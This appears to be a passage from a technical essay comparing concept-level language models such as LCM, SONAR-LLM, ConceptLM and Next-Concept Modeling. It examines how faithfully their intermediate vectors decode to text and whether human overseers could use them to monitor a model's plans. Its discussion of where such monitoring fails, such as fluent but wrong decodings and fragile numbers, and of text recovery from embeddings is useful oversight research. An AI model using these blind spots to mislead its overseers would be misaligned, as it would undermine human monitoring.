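$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{|s_t|}\log p\left(s_{t,i}\mid \hat e_t,\; s_{t,1},\dots,s_{t,i-1}\right), \qquad \hat e_t = f(e_1,\dots,e_{t-1})$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is token $i$ of the true sentence $t$, $e_1$ to $e_{t-1}$ are the vectors of the earlier sentences, $f$ is the transformer and $\hat e_t$ is its prediction. The program works backward through the decoder to find how each of the 1,024 numbers would have to change to make the true words more likely, and adjusts the transformer accordingly. The decoder itself stays frozen.

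Training with this loss, called cross-entropy, gives the model the probabilities that diffusion lacks. Multiplying the token probabilities gives a probability for the whole sentence, so developers can measure the model's loss on unseen text in the usual way and rank possible next sentences. The loss also compares right answers with wrong ones, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1 and making "Classes" more likely makes the others less likely. Barrault and colleagues suspected that diffusion was missing this kind of comparison. Because there is no noise to remove, a text of 20 sentences takes 20 passes through the transformer, compared with 800 steps for a diffusion LCM.

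Another advantage is that SONAR-LLM's loss is high only if an error in the predicted vector makes the correct words less likely. Squared error penalises errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction, even though one small change to a SONAR vector may leave the decoded sentence unchanged while another of the same size may replace a name.

The drawback is that the loss depends on wording again. If the true sentence is "Lessons started again on Thursday", a vector for "Classes resumed on Thursday" may get a high loss even though it has the right meaning. Squared error penalizes such a vector less, because SONAR places paraphrases close together. SONAR-LLM's training therefore separates meaning from wording less than LCM's does.

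Cross-entropy also favours vectors that the decoder could turn into any of several plausible next sentences. Suppose half of all such stories continue with the classes and half with the engineers inspecting the pillars. SONAR-LLM takes no random noise as input, so it has to output the same vector in both cases. If the decoder would write the classes sentence from that vector with probability 0.9 and the engineers sentence with probability 0.001, the average loss is 3.5, since −ln 0.9 is 0.1 and −ln 0.001 is 6.9. If it would write either sentence with probability 0.5, the loss is only 0.69. This should do less harm than averaging does in Base-LCM, because the decoder can choose between the sentences with its first token and then stay with that choice, writing about the school once it has written "Classes".

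It is unclear how often this happens. SONAR's decoder learned from single-sentence vectors, so there may be no vector that it would decode into two unrelated sentences equally often. But if such vectors exist, an overseer who decodes one of them once will see only one of its possible continuations, much as they would from a single run of a diffusion LCM.

The researchers gave SONAR-LLM the same architecture as their squared-error LCM, Base-LCM, but a different loss, so comparing the two helps show the loss's effect. SONAR-LLM wrote better stories than both the squared-error and diffusion LCMs, but worse than a token-level model. Training the decoder along with the transformer mainly helped with retrieving exact numbers.

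They also calculated how much computation generation requires. For models with 600 million parameters, SONAR-LLM needs less computation than a token-level model once a text exceeds about 4,096 tokens. Below that length, the encoder and decoder add more computation than the model saves elsewhere. But they assume 60 tokens per sentence, while Barrault and colleagues assume 10 to 20. With shorter sentences, the same text needs more vectors, so a text would probably have to be longer before SONAR-LLM needed less computation.

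### Sentence vectors as a memory

*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) also uses the sentence as its unit, but its model produces a sentence's vector only after writing the sentence. The paper starts from research on human memory, which suggests that people soon forget the exact wording of what they hear but remember the events it described.

The Thought Gestalt model writes each sentence one token at a time. It then converts its internal state at the end-of-sentence marker, taken from halfway up the network, into a single vector. This vector goes into a memory that holds vectors for the 40 most recent sentences. While writing the next sentence, the model can use that sentence's tokens so far and the vectors in memory, but not the words of earlier sentences. In the flood story, it would write "The school sent its pupils home" with access to one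 vector for the rising river and another for the closed bridge.

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland train the whole model on next-token prediction, with no separate encoder and no loss applied directly to these vectors. If the model predicts a word in the tenth sentence badly, the training program traces the error back through the memory to the computations that produced the earlier vectors, and adjusts those too. The vectors therefore come to contain information that helps the model predict later text. When the researchers stopped errors from passing back through the memory, the model lost its advantage.

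They measured that advantage against GPT-2 models of matching size on Wikipedia text, using perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With 85 million parameters (not counting token embeddings) and 50 million training tokens, Thought Gestalt reached 23.2 and GPT-2 reached 24.0. The researchers estimate that GPT-2 would need 5–8% more data or 33–42% more parameters to catch up. Thought Gestalt also learned faster to reverse a relation between father and son. Token-level models often fail at such reversals, and may not infer "B is A" after training on "A is B". All of these experiments were very small, and 50 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the Pythia models discussed below trained on.

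In one control experiment, the researchers stored a vector for each fixed-length span of tokens instead of each sentence, and the gains shrank. This suggests that sentence boundaries are better places to summarise than arbitrary points in the text, at least when the model retains only the summary.

These vectors give an overseer little advance warning, because they represent sentences the model has already written and there is no decoder to turn them into text. A vector may contain hints about later sentences, since training rewards information that will be useful later, but finding them would require the same kind of probing as in a token-level model.

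### Predicting the next four tokens

The largest of these models, ContextLM, ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview, divide text into chunks of four tokens, regardless of content, instead of into sentences. All three come from overlapping groups at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, counting from the second sentence of the flood story gives the chunks "By morning the town", "had closed the bridge", ". The school sent" and "its pupils home." The third chunk contains the end of one sentence and the beginning of the next.

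Two of these models call the vector for such a chunk a "concept". *Conceptizer* (2026) notes that each paper in this area defines the word in its own way, and adds a definition based on a fixed vocabulary of concepts, with training targets that come from words that are synonyms in their context.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings*, introduced the simplest of the three chunk models, ContextLM. It works as follows:

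1. A token encoder, made of ordinary transformer layers, computes an internal state for each token.
2. The program averages the states of the four tokens in each chunk to get one vector per chunk.
3. A two-layer "context predictor" takes the vectors of the chunks so far and predicts one for the next chunk.
4. The program adds this prediction to the token states that the model uses to write the next chunk.
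5. A token decoder predicts each token from these combined states.

Dai and colleagues train ContextLM only on the probability it assigns to the correct tokens, so nothing forces the predicted vector to resemble the one the model later computes from the real chunk. Each predicted vector influences four tokens, and training adds up the corrections from all four, which favours information useful for the whole chunk.

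ConceptLM adds such a target. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, cut each chunk vector into segments and gave each segment its own codebook of 64 entries. (Quant-LCM also uses many codebooks, but applies them one after another to the whole vector.) ConceptLM predicts a weighted blend of entries for each segment and joins the blends to form the predicted vector. Its loss has three parts:

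$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{next concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{codebook}}$$

The next-concept loss is the squared error between the predicted vector and the actual vector of the next chunk. The codebook loss keeps the codebook entries close to the vectors the model produces. As in ContextLM, the model adds the predicted vector to the token states before the decoder generates the tokens.

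Liu and colleagues compared both designs with GPT-2 models. They added two layers to the GPT-2 models so that all the models had about the same number of parameters. The table shows the average perplexity on four sets of text.

| Size of the original GPT-2 | GPT-2 with two more layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 99.1 | 87.2 | 84.8 |
| 355 million | 52.6 | 43.1 | 40.5 |
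| 774 million | 32.9 | 31.8 | 29.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 30.0 | 25.9 | 26.4 |

Both designs do better than the enlarged GPT-2 at every size, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more parameters. The explicit target in ConceptLM gives a further gain at the three smaller sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, ConceptLM's average is slightly worse than ContextLM's because of one dataset, but it is ahead on the other three.

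These GPT-2 models trained on only about 8 billion tokens. Dai and colleagues also trained ContextLM versions of Pythia, another family of token-level models, on 300 billion tokens. The gain shrank as the models grew. On text like Pythia's training data, ContextLM lowered perplexity by 18% at 70 million parameters (from 18.27 to 14.96) but by only 1.4% at 1.4 billion (from 7.26 to 7.16). Liu and colleagues later added ConceptLM's components to Llama 3.1 8B, an existing token-level model, and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 0.4 points higher on four benchmarks than a token-level counterpart.

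### The chunk method at 8.9 billion parameters

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* applies ConceptLM's method on a much larger scale. The researchers split the 32-layer design of OLMo-3-7B, an open token-level model, into a 16-layer encoder and a 16-layer decoder, and put an eight-layer concept module between them. The model has 8.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. It divides each chunk vector into 32 segments with 128 codebook entries each, which allows about 10⁶⁷ combinations.

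NCP-ArchPreview reached OLMo-3-7B's final training loss after 51.3% of the tokens. At the end of this first stage, it averaged 49.0 on the benchmarks, compared with OLMo's 46.6, and led by 6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After a second stage of training on more selective data, its lead in the benchmark average narrowed to 0.6 points, at 57.6 to 57.0. It was then slightly worse than OLMo at programming. The researchers suggest this is because only about a tenth of the second-stage data was code.

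NCP-ArchPreview has about a quarter more parameters than OLMo-3-7B, which gives it an advantage in this comparison, so the researchers also trained a 40-layer OLMo with about as many parameters as NCP-ArchPreview for the first 200 billion tokens. NCP-ArchPreview nearly matched the loss of this larger OLMo with only 85% of the computation, because its concept module runs once for every four tokens. These results support chunk prediction more as a way to save computation than as a way to get a better model from a given number of parameters.

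Some of the improvement also comes from additional connections in NCP-ArchPreview that let a layer use the outputs of many earlier layers, rather than from predicting concepts. In a version with about a billion parameters, these connections alone reduced the loss from 2.259 to 2.227. In a separate comparison at 3 billion parameters, the researchers gave OLMo the same kind of connections, and NCP-ArchPreview's loss was still 0.010 lower. The two experiments differ in model size and in how the researchers averaged the loss, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the connections matter at least as much as the concepts.

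A further experiment shows that the decoder uses the predicted vectors. The researchers trained only the codebooks and the layers that choose among their entries, 17 million of the model's 8.9 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The average score on two mathematics tests rose from 30.6 to 34.8. Since the rest of the model was unchanged, the improvement must have come through the predicted chunk vectors. This meets part of the definition of a plan, because changing the vectors changed the text. But each vector covers only about three words, and the experiment changed the whole codebook rather than making a particular edit.

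Liu and colleagues describe ConceptLM as implicitly planning before it generates. This is planning only in a narrow sense, because the model predicts each chunk vector shortly before generating the chunk's four tokens. For example, it predicts the vector for "had closed the bridge" after it has already written "By morning the town".

Unlike LCM's decoder, the chunk models' decoders have the state of every earlier token, so a poor prediction of the next chunk does little harm and a good one helps. This probably explains why the chunk models can match or beat token-level models while SONAR-LLM falls behind. The chunk vectors are also less useful to an overseer, because the decoder can get much of the content from the token states and the vector doesn't have to contain everything the next four tokens will convey.

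Other researchers let the model learn where each unit begins and ends. According to *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026), Dynamic Large Concept Models learns these boundaries, compresses each variable-length span of tokens into a "concept" and moves more of its computation to the shorter sequence of concepts. A related system, ConceptMoE, lets developers set the average level of compression, and *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* trains a single model to work at several levels. Dynamic Large Concept Models has a similar name to Meta's LCM, but its units are spans of tokens rather than sentences, and a main aim is to use computation more efficiently.

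### From a rough version to a finished text

All the models described so far generate text from left to right, whether by sentence, chunk or token. *Next-Concept Modeling* (Kumbong, Khare and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University and the company Together AI, instead generates a whole text at once, starting with a few coarse codes and then adding more detailed ones.

They first train an encoder, a set of codebooks and a decoder. The encoder turns a text of, say, 128 tokens into 128 vectors. For the first level, the program shrinks this sequence to a much shorter one and replaces each vector in it with the nearest codebook entry. It then stretches the result back to full length, subtracts it from the original vectors and encodes the remainder with a longer sequence of codes. If $r_k$ stands for the codes at level $k$, the approximation after that level is

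$$\hat z^{(k)} = \hat z^{(k-1)} + R_k\left(e_k(r_k)\right)$$

where $e_k$ looks up the codebook entries and $R_k$ stretches them to full length. The last level has one code for every token, so the codes as a whole don't compress the text. They let the decoder restore it almost perfectly, with 99.99% of tokens correct on web text.

During training, the program often discards the finer levels at random, and the decoder has to reconstruct the text from the remaining ones. This encourages the encoder to put the most important information into the early levels, and it trains the decoder to turn incomplete codes into text.

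A transformer then learns to generate the codes level by level. It predicts all codes of a level at the same time, using the sum of the earlier levels:

$$p(r_1,\dots,r_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{i} p\left(r_k^i\mid \hat z^{(k-1)}\right)$$

Here $r_k^i$ is code number $i$ at level $k$. The program draws the codes within a level independently, which can produce contradictions. If a story could be about a girl or a boy, one part of the text might receive a code for the girl and another a code for the boy. An earlier, coarser code can prevent this by choosing one of them for the whole text. Kumbong and colleagues also replace some of the model's input codes with random ones during training, so that it learns to continue from imperfect input.

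Anyone can decode the text after each level. Kumbong and colleagues show this for the English translation of a German sentence about the concern that small and medium-sized companies remain vulnerable to hacking and surveillance. After the first of 11 levels, the translation was "However, it is a important to the the and the." "Medium-sized enterprises" appeared at level 4, "surveillance" at level 6 and "vulnerable" at level 7. "Hacking" appeared at level 8, then disappeared and returned only in the final version. The decoded early levels are therefore more like a garbled draft than an outline, and an overseer who read them could miss something important.

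The coarse levels can still determine a good deal about a text. In another test, Kumbong and colleagues encoded a children's story about a girl who is cold, wraps herself in a leaf and finds a box of wraps that begin to move. They kept the first three of 12 levels and had the model regenerate the rest. The girl puts on a scarf in one new version and a sweater in another, and each time the garment starts to move. The first three levels had fixed the course of events but not the objects. Of the designs discussed here, this comes closest to the speaker's outline that Barrault and colleagues had in mind, because a small number of codes shapes a whole story before the model generates the details. However, the evidence is limited to a few examples, with stories of 128 tokens.

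Kumbong and colleagues mainly compare their model with diffusion language models that refine all the tokens of a text in parallel. With about 100 million parameters, it generates text of similar or better quality 10 to 31 times as fast, depending on the dataset. Against token-level models, the results are mixed:

| Test | Token-level model | Next-Concept Modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, perplexity (lower is better) | 8.9 | 15.4 |
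| Web text, perplexity (lower is better) | 35.5 | 83.1 |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 25.2 | 22.6 |
| One-sentence news summaries, ROUGE-L | 24.4 | 28.0 |
| Hard Sudoku puzzles solved | 1.0% | 86.1% |

GPT-2-large, a larger token-level model, computed the perplexity of the generated texts in the first two tests. ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures overlap with a reference text. The Sudoku result shows the advantage of a coarse-to-fine order, since Next-Concept Modeling works on the entire board at every level and can correct earlier mistakes, whereas a token-level model fills in the cells from left to right and can't go back. But each test used a separately trained model, and the largest, trained only on news sentences, has 725 million parameters. The results for stories and web text suggest that the method is still much worse than token-level prediction at open-ended writing.

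### Which vectors a decoder can turn into text

A person can read an intermediate vector directly only if a decoder can turn it into text without receiving the surrounding tokens. LCM, SONAR-LLM and Next-Concept Modeling have such decoders. In ContextLM, ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview, the decoder always receives the chunk vector with token states, so it never learns to work from the vector alone. Researchers could train a separate network to translate these vectors into text, but if the translation made no sense, they would have to find out whether the problem was in the vector or the translator.

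The middle column of the table below shows whether the model determines what comes next from concept vectors alone, before the decoder writes the words. The entry is "no" if token states also contribute.

| Model | Is the unit a sentence? | Does prediction run only on concept vectors? | Can a decoder turn a vector into text without the surrounding tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
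| SONAR-LLM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thought Gestalt | Yes | No, it predicts tokens | No |
| ContextLM | No, four tokens | No | No |
| ConceptLM | No, four tokens | No | No |
| NCP-ArchPreview | No, four tokens | No | No |
| Next-Concept Modeling | No, levels of codes for a whole text | Yes, except that it also uses the tokens of any prompt | Yes, but the early levels give garbled text |

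## How accurately can a vector be turned back into text?

Researchers can compare decoded text with the original if the SONAR encoder made the vector from a real sentence, but not if a model such as LCM predicted the vector, because then there is no original. Tests on real sentences therefore show how much the encoder and decoder can preserve at best, but not whether the decoder handles predicted vectors correctly.

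### Vectors of real sentences

When choosing LCM's sentence splitter, Barrault and colleagues scored the decoded sentences with BLEU, which compares runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100\; b\,\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the decoded text that also occur in the original, and $b$ is a penalty that applies only if the decoded text is too short.

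Suppose the decoder changes "town" to "city" in "By morning the town had closed the bridge." Counting the full stop as a word, 8 of 9 single words still match, as do 6 of 8 pairs, 4 of 7 triples and 2 of 6 runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of 60. If the decoder instead changes "bridge" to "road", the score is 75, although this mistake is more serious, because BLEU measures only how much of the wording matches.

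In the splitter test, versions without a length limit scored lower at every sentence length. In a separate test on English text, SONAR's standard decoder scored 79.5 on FLORES, a set of sentences for testing translation, and 75.7 on web pages from C4. In the made-up example, one wrong word in a short sentence lowered the score to about the same level. Scores are probably lower in other languages, since SONAR averaged only 41.7 over 200 languages in the trials by Duquenne and colleagues.

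A single vector can still preserve most of the information needed for translation. Janeiro and colleagues measured translation into English with chrF++, which counts overlaps in both characters and words. The original SONAR scored 52.9 and their rebuilt version scored 55.4. A 3-billion-parameter NLLB model, whose decoder receives a vector for every token, scored 55.8. The rebuilt SONAR started from a LLaMA language model, so better training may be compensating for some of the information lost by using a single vector.

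### What happens when the vector is slightly wrong

A predicted vector is unlikely to match the vector of any real sentence exactly, so it matters how much a small error changes the decoded text. Barrault and colleagues call a sentence fragile if a little noise in its vector destroys its meaning. For a text fragment $w$ with vector $x$, they define

$$\text{fragility}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}\left[\text{score}\left(w,\, w_{\alpha,\varepsilon}\right)\right]$$

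$$w_{\alpha,\varepsilon} = \text{decode}\left(\text{denormalize}\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\text{normalize}(x) + \sqrt{\alpha}\;\varepsilon\right)\right)$$

The program rescales the vector's coordinates as Base-LCM does, mixes in random noise $\varepsilon$, undoes the rescaling and decodes the result. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it multiplies the rescaled vector by 0.95 and the noise by 0.32, and at $\alpha = 0.9$ it swaps these weights. The score measures how similar the decoded text is to the original text. Because of the minus sign, a higher value means a more fragile sentence.

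The researchers applied this to 50 million text fragments at nine noise levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. They compared the decoded text with the original using BLEU and the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings from mGTE, an encoder unrelated to SONAR. As noise increased, BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity. This suggests that the exact wording is lost before the general meaning, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

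Without noise, BLEU was only 1–2% lower for long sentences than for short ones, but with noise it dropped much faster for long sentences. The decoder may therefore reproduce a long sentence well from its own vector but fail when LCM's prediction is slightly off. Shorter pieces tolerate noise better on average, but cutting a sentence in the wrong place can produce a piece that tolerates it worse than the whole sentence.

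The most fragile 5% was mostly links, references, unique identifiers, numbers and text that mixes languages. Short technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. Barrault and colleagues suspect that SONAR wasn't trained on such text, or that its tokenizer handles it badly. Account numbers and amounts of money are therefore among the parts of a decoded sentence that an overseer can trust least.

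In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sentence from a US regulation that puts the cost of some provisions at $29 million, with a range of $7.7 to $87 million. They added a small amount of noise to its SONAR vector ten times and decoded each result. All ten decoded sentences kept the $29 million but got the range wrong. Some gave $77 to $87 million, others $7.7 to $8.7 million, and one gave $7,700 to $8,700. Nearly all the sentences were otherwise fluent and close to the original.

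The noise vectors were only about 0.03 long, whereas Base-LCM's predictions on C4 were on average at least 0.057 away from the vectors of the sentences the decoder wrote for them. But Kersting and colleagues don't show what the decoder wrote without noise, so it may have got the range wrong even then.

### A decoder trained on noisy vectors

Barrault and colleagues trained a SONAR decoder further on English text, with random noise added to the vectors, to make decoding more robust. They then compared this decoder with the standard one on clean vectors.

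| Source of the sentences | Standard decoder (BLEU) | Noise-trained decoder (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 79.5 | 88.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail news articles | 75.9 | 87.6 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 70.5 | 85.6 |
| C4 web pages | 75.7 | 87.5 |

The improvement is large, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from the noise. The new decoder was also specialised for English and trained on the same kind of text as LCM, while the standard one covers 200 languages. A third decoder with the same extra training but no noise would show how much the noise contributes.

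The noise training probably explains more of the new decoder's advantage on noisy vectors, where its scores fell much more slowly than the standard decoder's. A sentence's fragility therefore depends on the decoder as well as the vector.

### Retrieving exact numbers

*SONAR-LLM* tests recall of exact details with a "needle in a haystack" task, in which the model has to find a number hidden in a long text and reproduce it. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this task, gave exactly the right answer 21.6% of the time with the usual frozen decoder and 41% of the time when the decoder was trained along with the transformer.

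The encoder stayed the same, so the vectors must have contained many of the numbers that the first model failed to reproduce. The remaining errors could have occurred because the encoder lost the number, the transformer picked the wrong one, or the decoder wrote it incorrectly.

Training the decoder reduced the loss on unseen text by more than 10% but didn't significantly improve summaries of news articles. The researchers conclude that this training is worthwhile mainly for numbers, symbols and code.

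Training a transformer and decoder together could produce vectors that work with the new decoder but that the original SONAR decoder would turn into different text. An overseer would then lose an independent way of checking the vectors. Decoding the same vectors with both decoders and comparing the results would show whether this had happened.

An experiment by Janeiro and colleagues shows how badly an encoder and decoder can become mismatched. They extended their encoder to thousands of languages while keeping the decoder fixed, and tried several training losses for the 200 languages the encoder already covered. One version used only the contrastive loss, which doesn't tie vectors to their old positions. Its vectors were about as good as the final version's for finding translations among decoys, with an error rate of 5.5% compared with 5.6%. But when the fixed decoder translated them into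 English, it scored only 31.0 on chrF++, compared with 56.0 for the final version.

The meaning was still in those vectors, or the search would have failed. Poor decoded text therefore doesn't prove that a vector lacks content.

### How much text one vector can hold

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that a program can recover text from its embedding even when the embedding model has no decoder, as most don't. Developers have often assumed this was impossible. The researchers trained one model to guess the text behind an embedding and another to correct the guess. In each round, the program embeds the current guess, and the second model revises the text using the difference between that embedding and the target.

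On passages of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right, even though its embedding had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the target. After 50 rounds, with several candidates kept at each, the method recovered 92% of the passages exactly. With an OpenAI embedding model, it recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens but 8% of passages of about 81 tokens.

These results suggest that decoding in a single attempt, as SONAR's decoder does, can miss information in the vector. They also show that a text can differ from the original and still have a very similar embedding. In one clinical note, the method turned the surname "Arntson" into "Arpson".

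Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to newer commercial models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, but 24.5% of general ones. Code was the hardest to recover. For ordinary prose, a standard measure of similarity in meaning stayed above 87 out of 100 for all three models tested, even where most reconstructions weren't exact. Elaasar and Lopes trained each model only once and didn't measure separately whether names and numbers were recovered correctly.

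These studies test the vectors that existing encoders produce. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, asked how much text any vector could hold. A vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each can distinguish at most $2^{db}$ texts, so the number of tokens $L$ it can encode has an upper limit:

$$L \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 2,048 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the limit is 1,931 tokens. For a vector with 1,024 numbers, like SONAR's, it would be about 965.

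To see how close a real model could get, Kuratov and colleagues froze a language model and optimised a single input vector separately for each text, without an encoder, until the model reproduced the text. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens this way with at least 99% accuracy. For random words, which a language model can't predict from context, the figure fell to 792. Trained encoders can usually compress text without loss by a factor of no more than about ten.

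The program made this test easier by supplying the correct previous tokens at every step. When Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Progressive Cramming* and let the model continue from its own output, average accuracy for 1,568 tokens fell from 99.96% to 40%. The first error usually came at the first or second token, and everything after it went wrong. When they instead built up the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each stage, one vector could hold 1,438 tokens on average.

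A model that can perfectly reproduce a text from a vector may still be unable to use its content. Tarasov and colleagues placed one of these vectors before the original text and gave the model ordinary language tasks. Its accuracy fell moderately on multiple-choice questions and collapsed almost completely when it had to write the answers. They conclude that the vector can make the model output a particular text without encoding the text's meaning in a usable form. They also found nearly orthogonal vectors that reproduced the same text equally well, so an overseer can't identify the vector from the decoded text alone.

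SONAR's limits are therefore probably due more to training than to vector size, as the plain-copying trial by Duquenne and colleagues also suggests.

### Fluent text from a vector that encodes no sentence

SONAR's decoder learned to translate sentences and restore damaged ones, so its training targets were nearly always proper sentences. It generates each token from both the vector and the tokens before it. After it has written "The town had closed the", it is likely to choose a noun such as "bridge" or "road" because of the English it has learned, even if the vector contains little information about what was closed. Barrault and colleagues suggest that when LCM predicts a vector unlike those of real sentences, the decoder may shift it toward the nearest plausible one.

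Kersting and colleagues decoded points on the line between the vectors of two restaurant reviews, one about terrible food and slow service and the other about excellent food and prompt service. The midpoint decoded into a well-formed sentence about excellent food and slow service.

This is a serious problem for oversight if the model averages. Suppose Base-LCM assigned equal probability to the two reviews and none to anything else. It would output a vector near the midpoint between their embeddings, and an overseer who decoded it would read a clear statement about a restaurant that matches neither review, with no grammatical errors to signal a problem.

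Other blends are easier to spot because the decoded text is absurd or broken. Kersting and colleagues decoded a random point between a sentence about careful planning that led to success and one about careless planning that led to failure. They got a grammatical sentence about a "pernicious intercontinental journey" and obstacle arrangements that were "timeless". The stories by the squared-error model in *SONAR-LLM* had poor grammar. Such text is a useful warning, but fluent text doesn't prove that the decoder has represented the vector accurately.

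Training a decoder on noisy vectors could further hide ambiguity in the vector, because the decoder learns to write a clean sentence even when the vector no longer fully determines which one. That suits a user who only wants readable output, but an overseer might be better served by a decoder whose text became visibly worse as the vector became more ambiguous.

Whether a decoding is correct also depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to show what LCM will write, the decoded text is correct by definition, because it is the output. But LCM continues from the predicted vector itself, not from the vector of the decoded sentence. If the two vectors differ, the text can misrepresent what the model is continuing from.

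### Checks on a decoded vector

The most direct way to check a decoding is to encode the text again and compare the result with the predicted vector. The round-trip distances from Barrault and colleagues are averages measured to the true next sentence, so they don't show whether a particular vector decoded badly. SONAR's similarity measure can also miss serious errors. Kersting and colleagues changed "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about additional funding, and the cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.96. When they instead inserted "not", which reversed the meaning, the similarity to the original was 0.98.

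A stricter version would use the correction method of Morris and colleagues, repeatedly revising the decoded text to bring its embedding as close as possible to the predicted vector. If this produced a different text with a much closer embedding, the decoder had probably made a mistake. If no text came close, the vector probably didn't represent a sentence.

An overseer could also compare the output of several decoders. Barrault and colleagues ran two on the same noisy vectors, but they compared average scores, not whether the decoders agreed on individual sentences. If two decoders disagreed about a sentence, at least one of them would be wrong. Agreement between these two would be weaker evidence, since both are SONAR decoders and could make the same errors. A decoder trained from scratch on different data would be a better check.

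Decoding the same vector into two languages and comparing the results can reveal errors without a second decoder. If the English version names a bridge and the German one a road, at least one of them is wrong. But the same decoder produces both versions, so it could make the same mistake in each, and the comparison would miss it. Barrault and colleagues used LCM to generate news summaries in 42 languages, but they scored them against reference summaries, not against one another.

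Adding a little noise to a vector before decoding it can show which details are unstable. In the ten versions of the regulation that Kersting and colleagues produced, the $29 million never changed, while the range took several forms. An overseer who didn't have the original could have concluded that the range was unreliable. But this check can't catch an error that the decoder makes every time.

Some properties of a text may be checkable from its vector without decoding. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that one SONAR coordinate has a correlation of −0.956 with text length over 790 examples. If that coordinate indicated a long sentence but the predicted vector decoded into five words, the result would be worth checking. However, the paper gives SONAR's vectors 768 coordinates, while LCM uses 1,024, so someone would first need to confirm the finding for LCM's version.

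Whisper, a speech-to-text model, can write a transcript for a recording that contains no speech. It also computes a probability that there is no speech, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) presents a method that intervenes only when this probability is high enough. As another check, developers could train a sentence decoder to output a similar warning when a vector encodes no sentence, using blends of unrelated sentences and random vectors as examples. They could also use these artificial vectors to test how often each of the other checks detects a bad vector and how often it raises a false alarm on a good one.

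## Is the sequence of sentence vectors a plan?

Even with a perfect decoder, an overseer can see beyond the next sentence only if the vectors contain information about later ones.

### Four tests for a plan

A single LCM vector is trivially a plan for its own sentence, but calling a sequence of vectors a plan for a longer text is a stronger claim. It breaks down into four tests:

- Does the representation exist before the model produces the text it describes? A summary of the flood story that the model computes after the last sentence isn't a plan, however accurate it is.
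- Does it cover more than the next sentence?
- Is it more abstract than the wording? An outline such as "flood, closures, recovery" could lead to many different stories, whereas a complete draft leads to one.
- Does changing it change what follows, and in the intended way? If someone replaces "recovery" with "evacuation", the later sentences should describe people leaving town. If they don't, the representation may be a good forecast, but the model isn't using it to write.

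The speaker's outline that Barrault and colleagues use to motivate LCM would pass all four.

### What the standard LCM settles in advance

LCM finishes each vector before starting the next, so when it predicts the vector for "Classes resumed on Thursday", nothing in the trajectory refers to the following sentence.

Software can run LCM to the end of a document before the decoder writes a word. The whole sequence of sentence vectors then exists before the text, but only because the software has postponed the decoding. A program could likewise let a token-level model finish a story before converting its token numbers into letters. The numbers would exist before the readable text, but they would be the same text in another form.

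LCM's training also discourages the model from including hints about later sentences in the vectors it predicts. SONAR encodes each sentence on its own, so the vector for "The school sent its pupils home" is the same whether the story continues with the classes or with the engineers. The loss penalises any deviation from that vector, including one that would record what happens next.

The sequence of sentence vectors is also not much more abstract than the text. It doesn't specify the language or exact wording, but decoding the sequence for a ten-sentence story still produces ten sentences.

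Changing one vector can change later sentences too, because LCM uses the new vector as context for everything that follows. This doesn't make the vector a plan for those sentences, since editing a sentence in a token-level model's text also changes what the model writes next. Stronger evidence of a plan would be a change to the fourth vector that altered the sixth sentence but not the fourth. That could happen only if the vector contained information that the decoded sentence leaves out.

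LCM's trajectory is therefore a record of the sentences it has chosen so far. Reading it early helps an overseer only if the software holds back the text until the overseer has finished reading.

### Could the hidden states look ahead?

A defender of LCM could reply that the vectors are only its output, and that a plan would be in its hidden states, the numbers its layers compute to produce each vector. People also speak one sentence at a time, though they may already know how the story ends.

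Training could well produce such a plan. In the Two-Tower model, the contextualizer computes a state for the third sentence, which the denoiser uses to predict every later sentence. During training, an error in predicting the sixth sentence therefore changes how the contextualizer processes the third. If estimating the story's direction at the third sentence would improve the prediction of the sixth, the contextualizer can learn to do so.

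Such a plan couldn't be complete, because whether the story continues with the classes or the engineers depends on the random noise that the denoiser starts from, which the contextualizer can't access. Until the fourth vector is finished, the contextualizer's states can at most represent how likely each continuation is and what the continuations have in common, for example that the water will go down.

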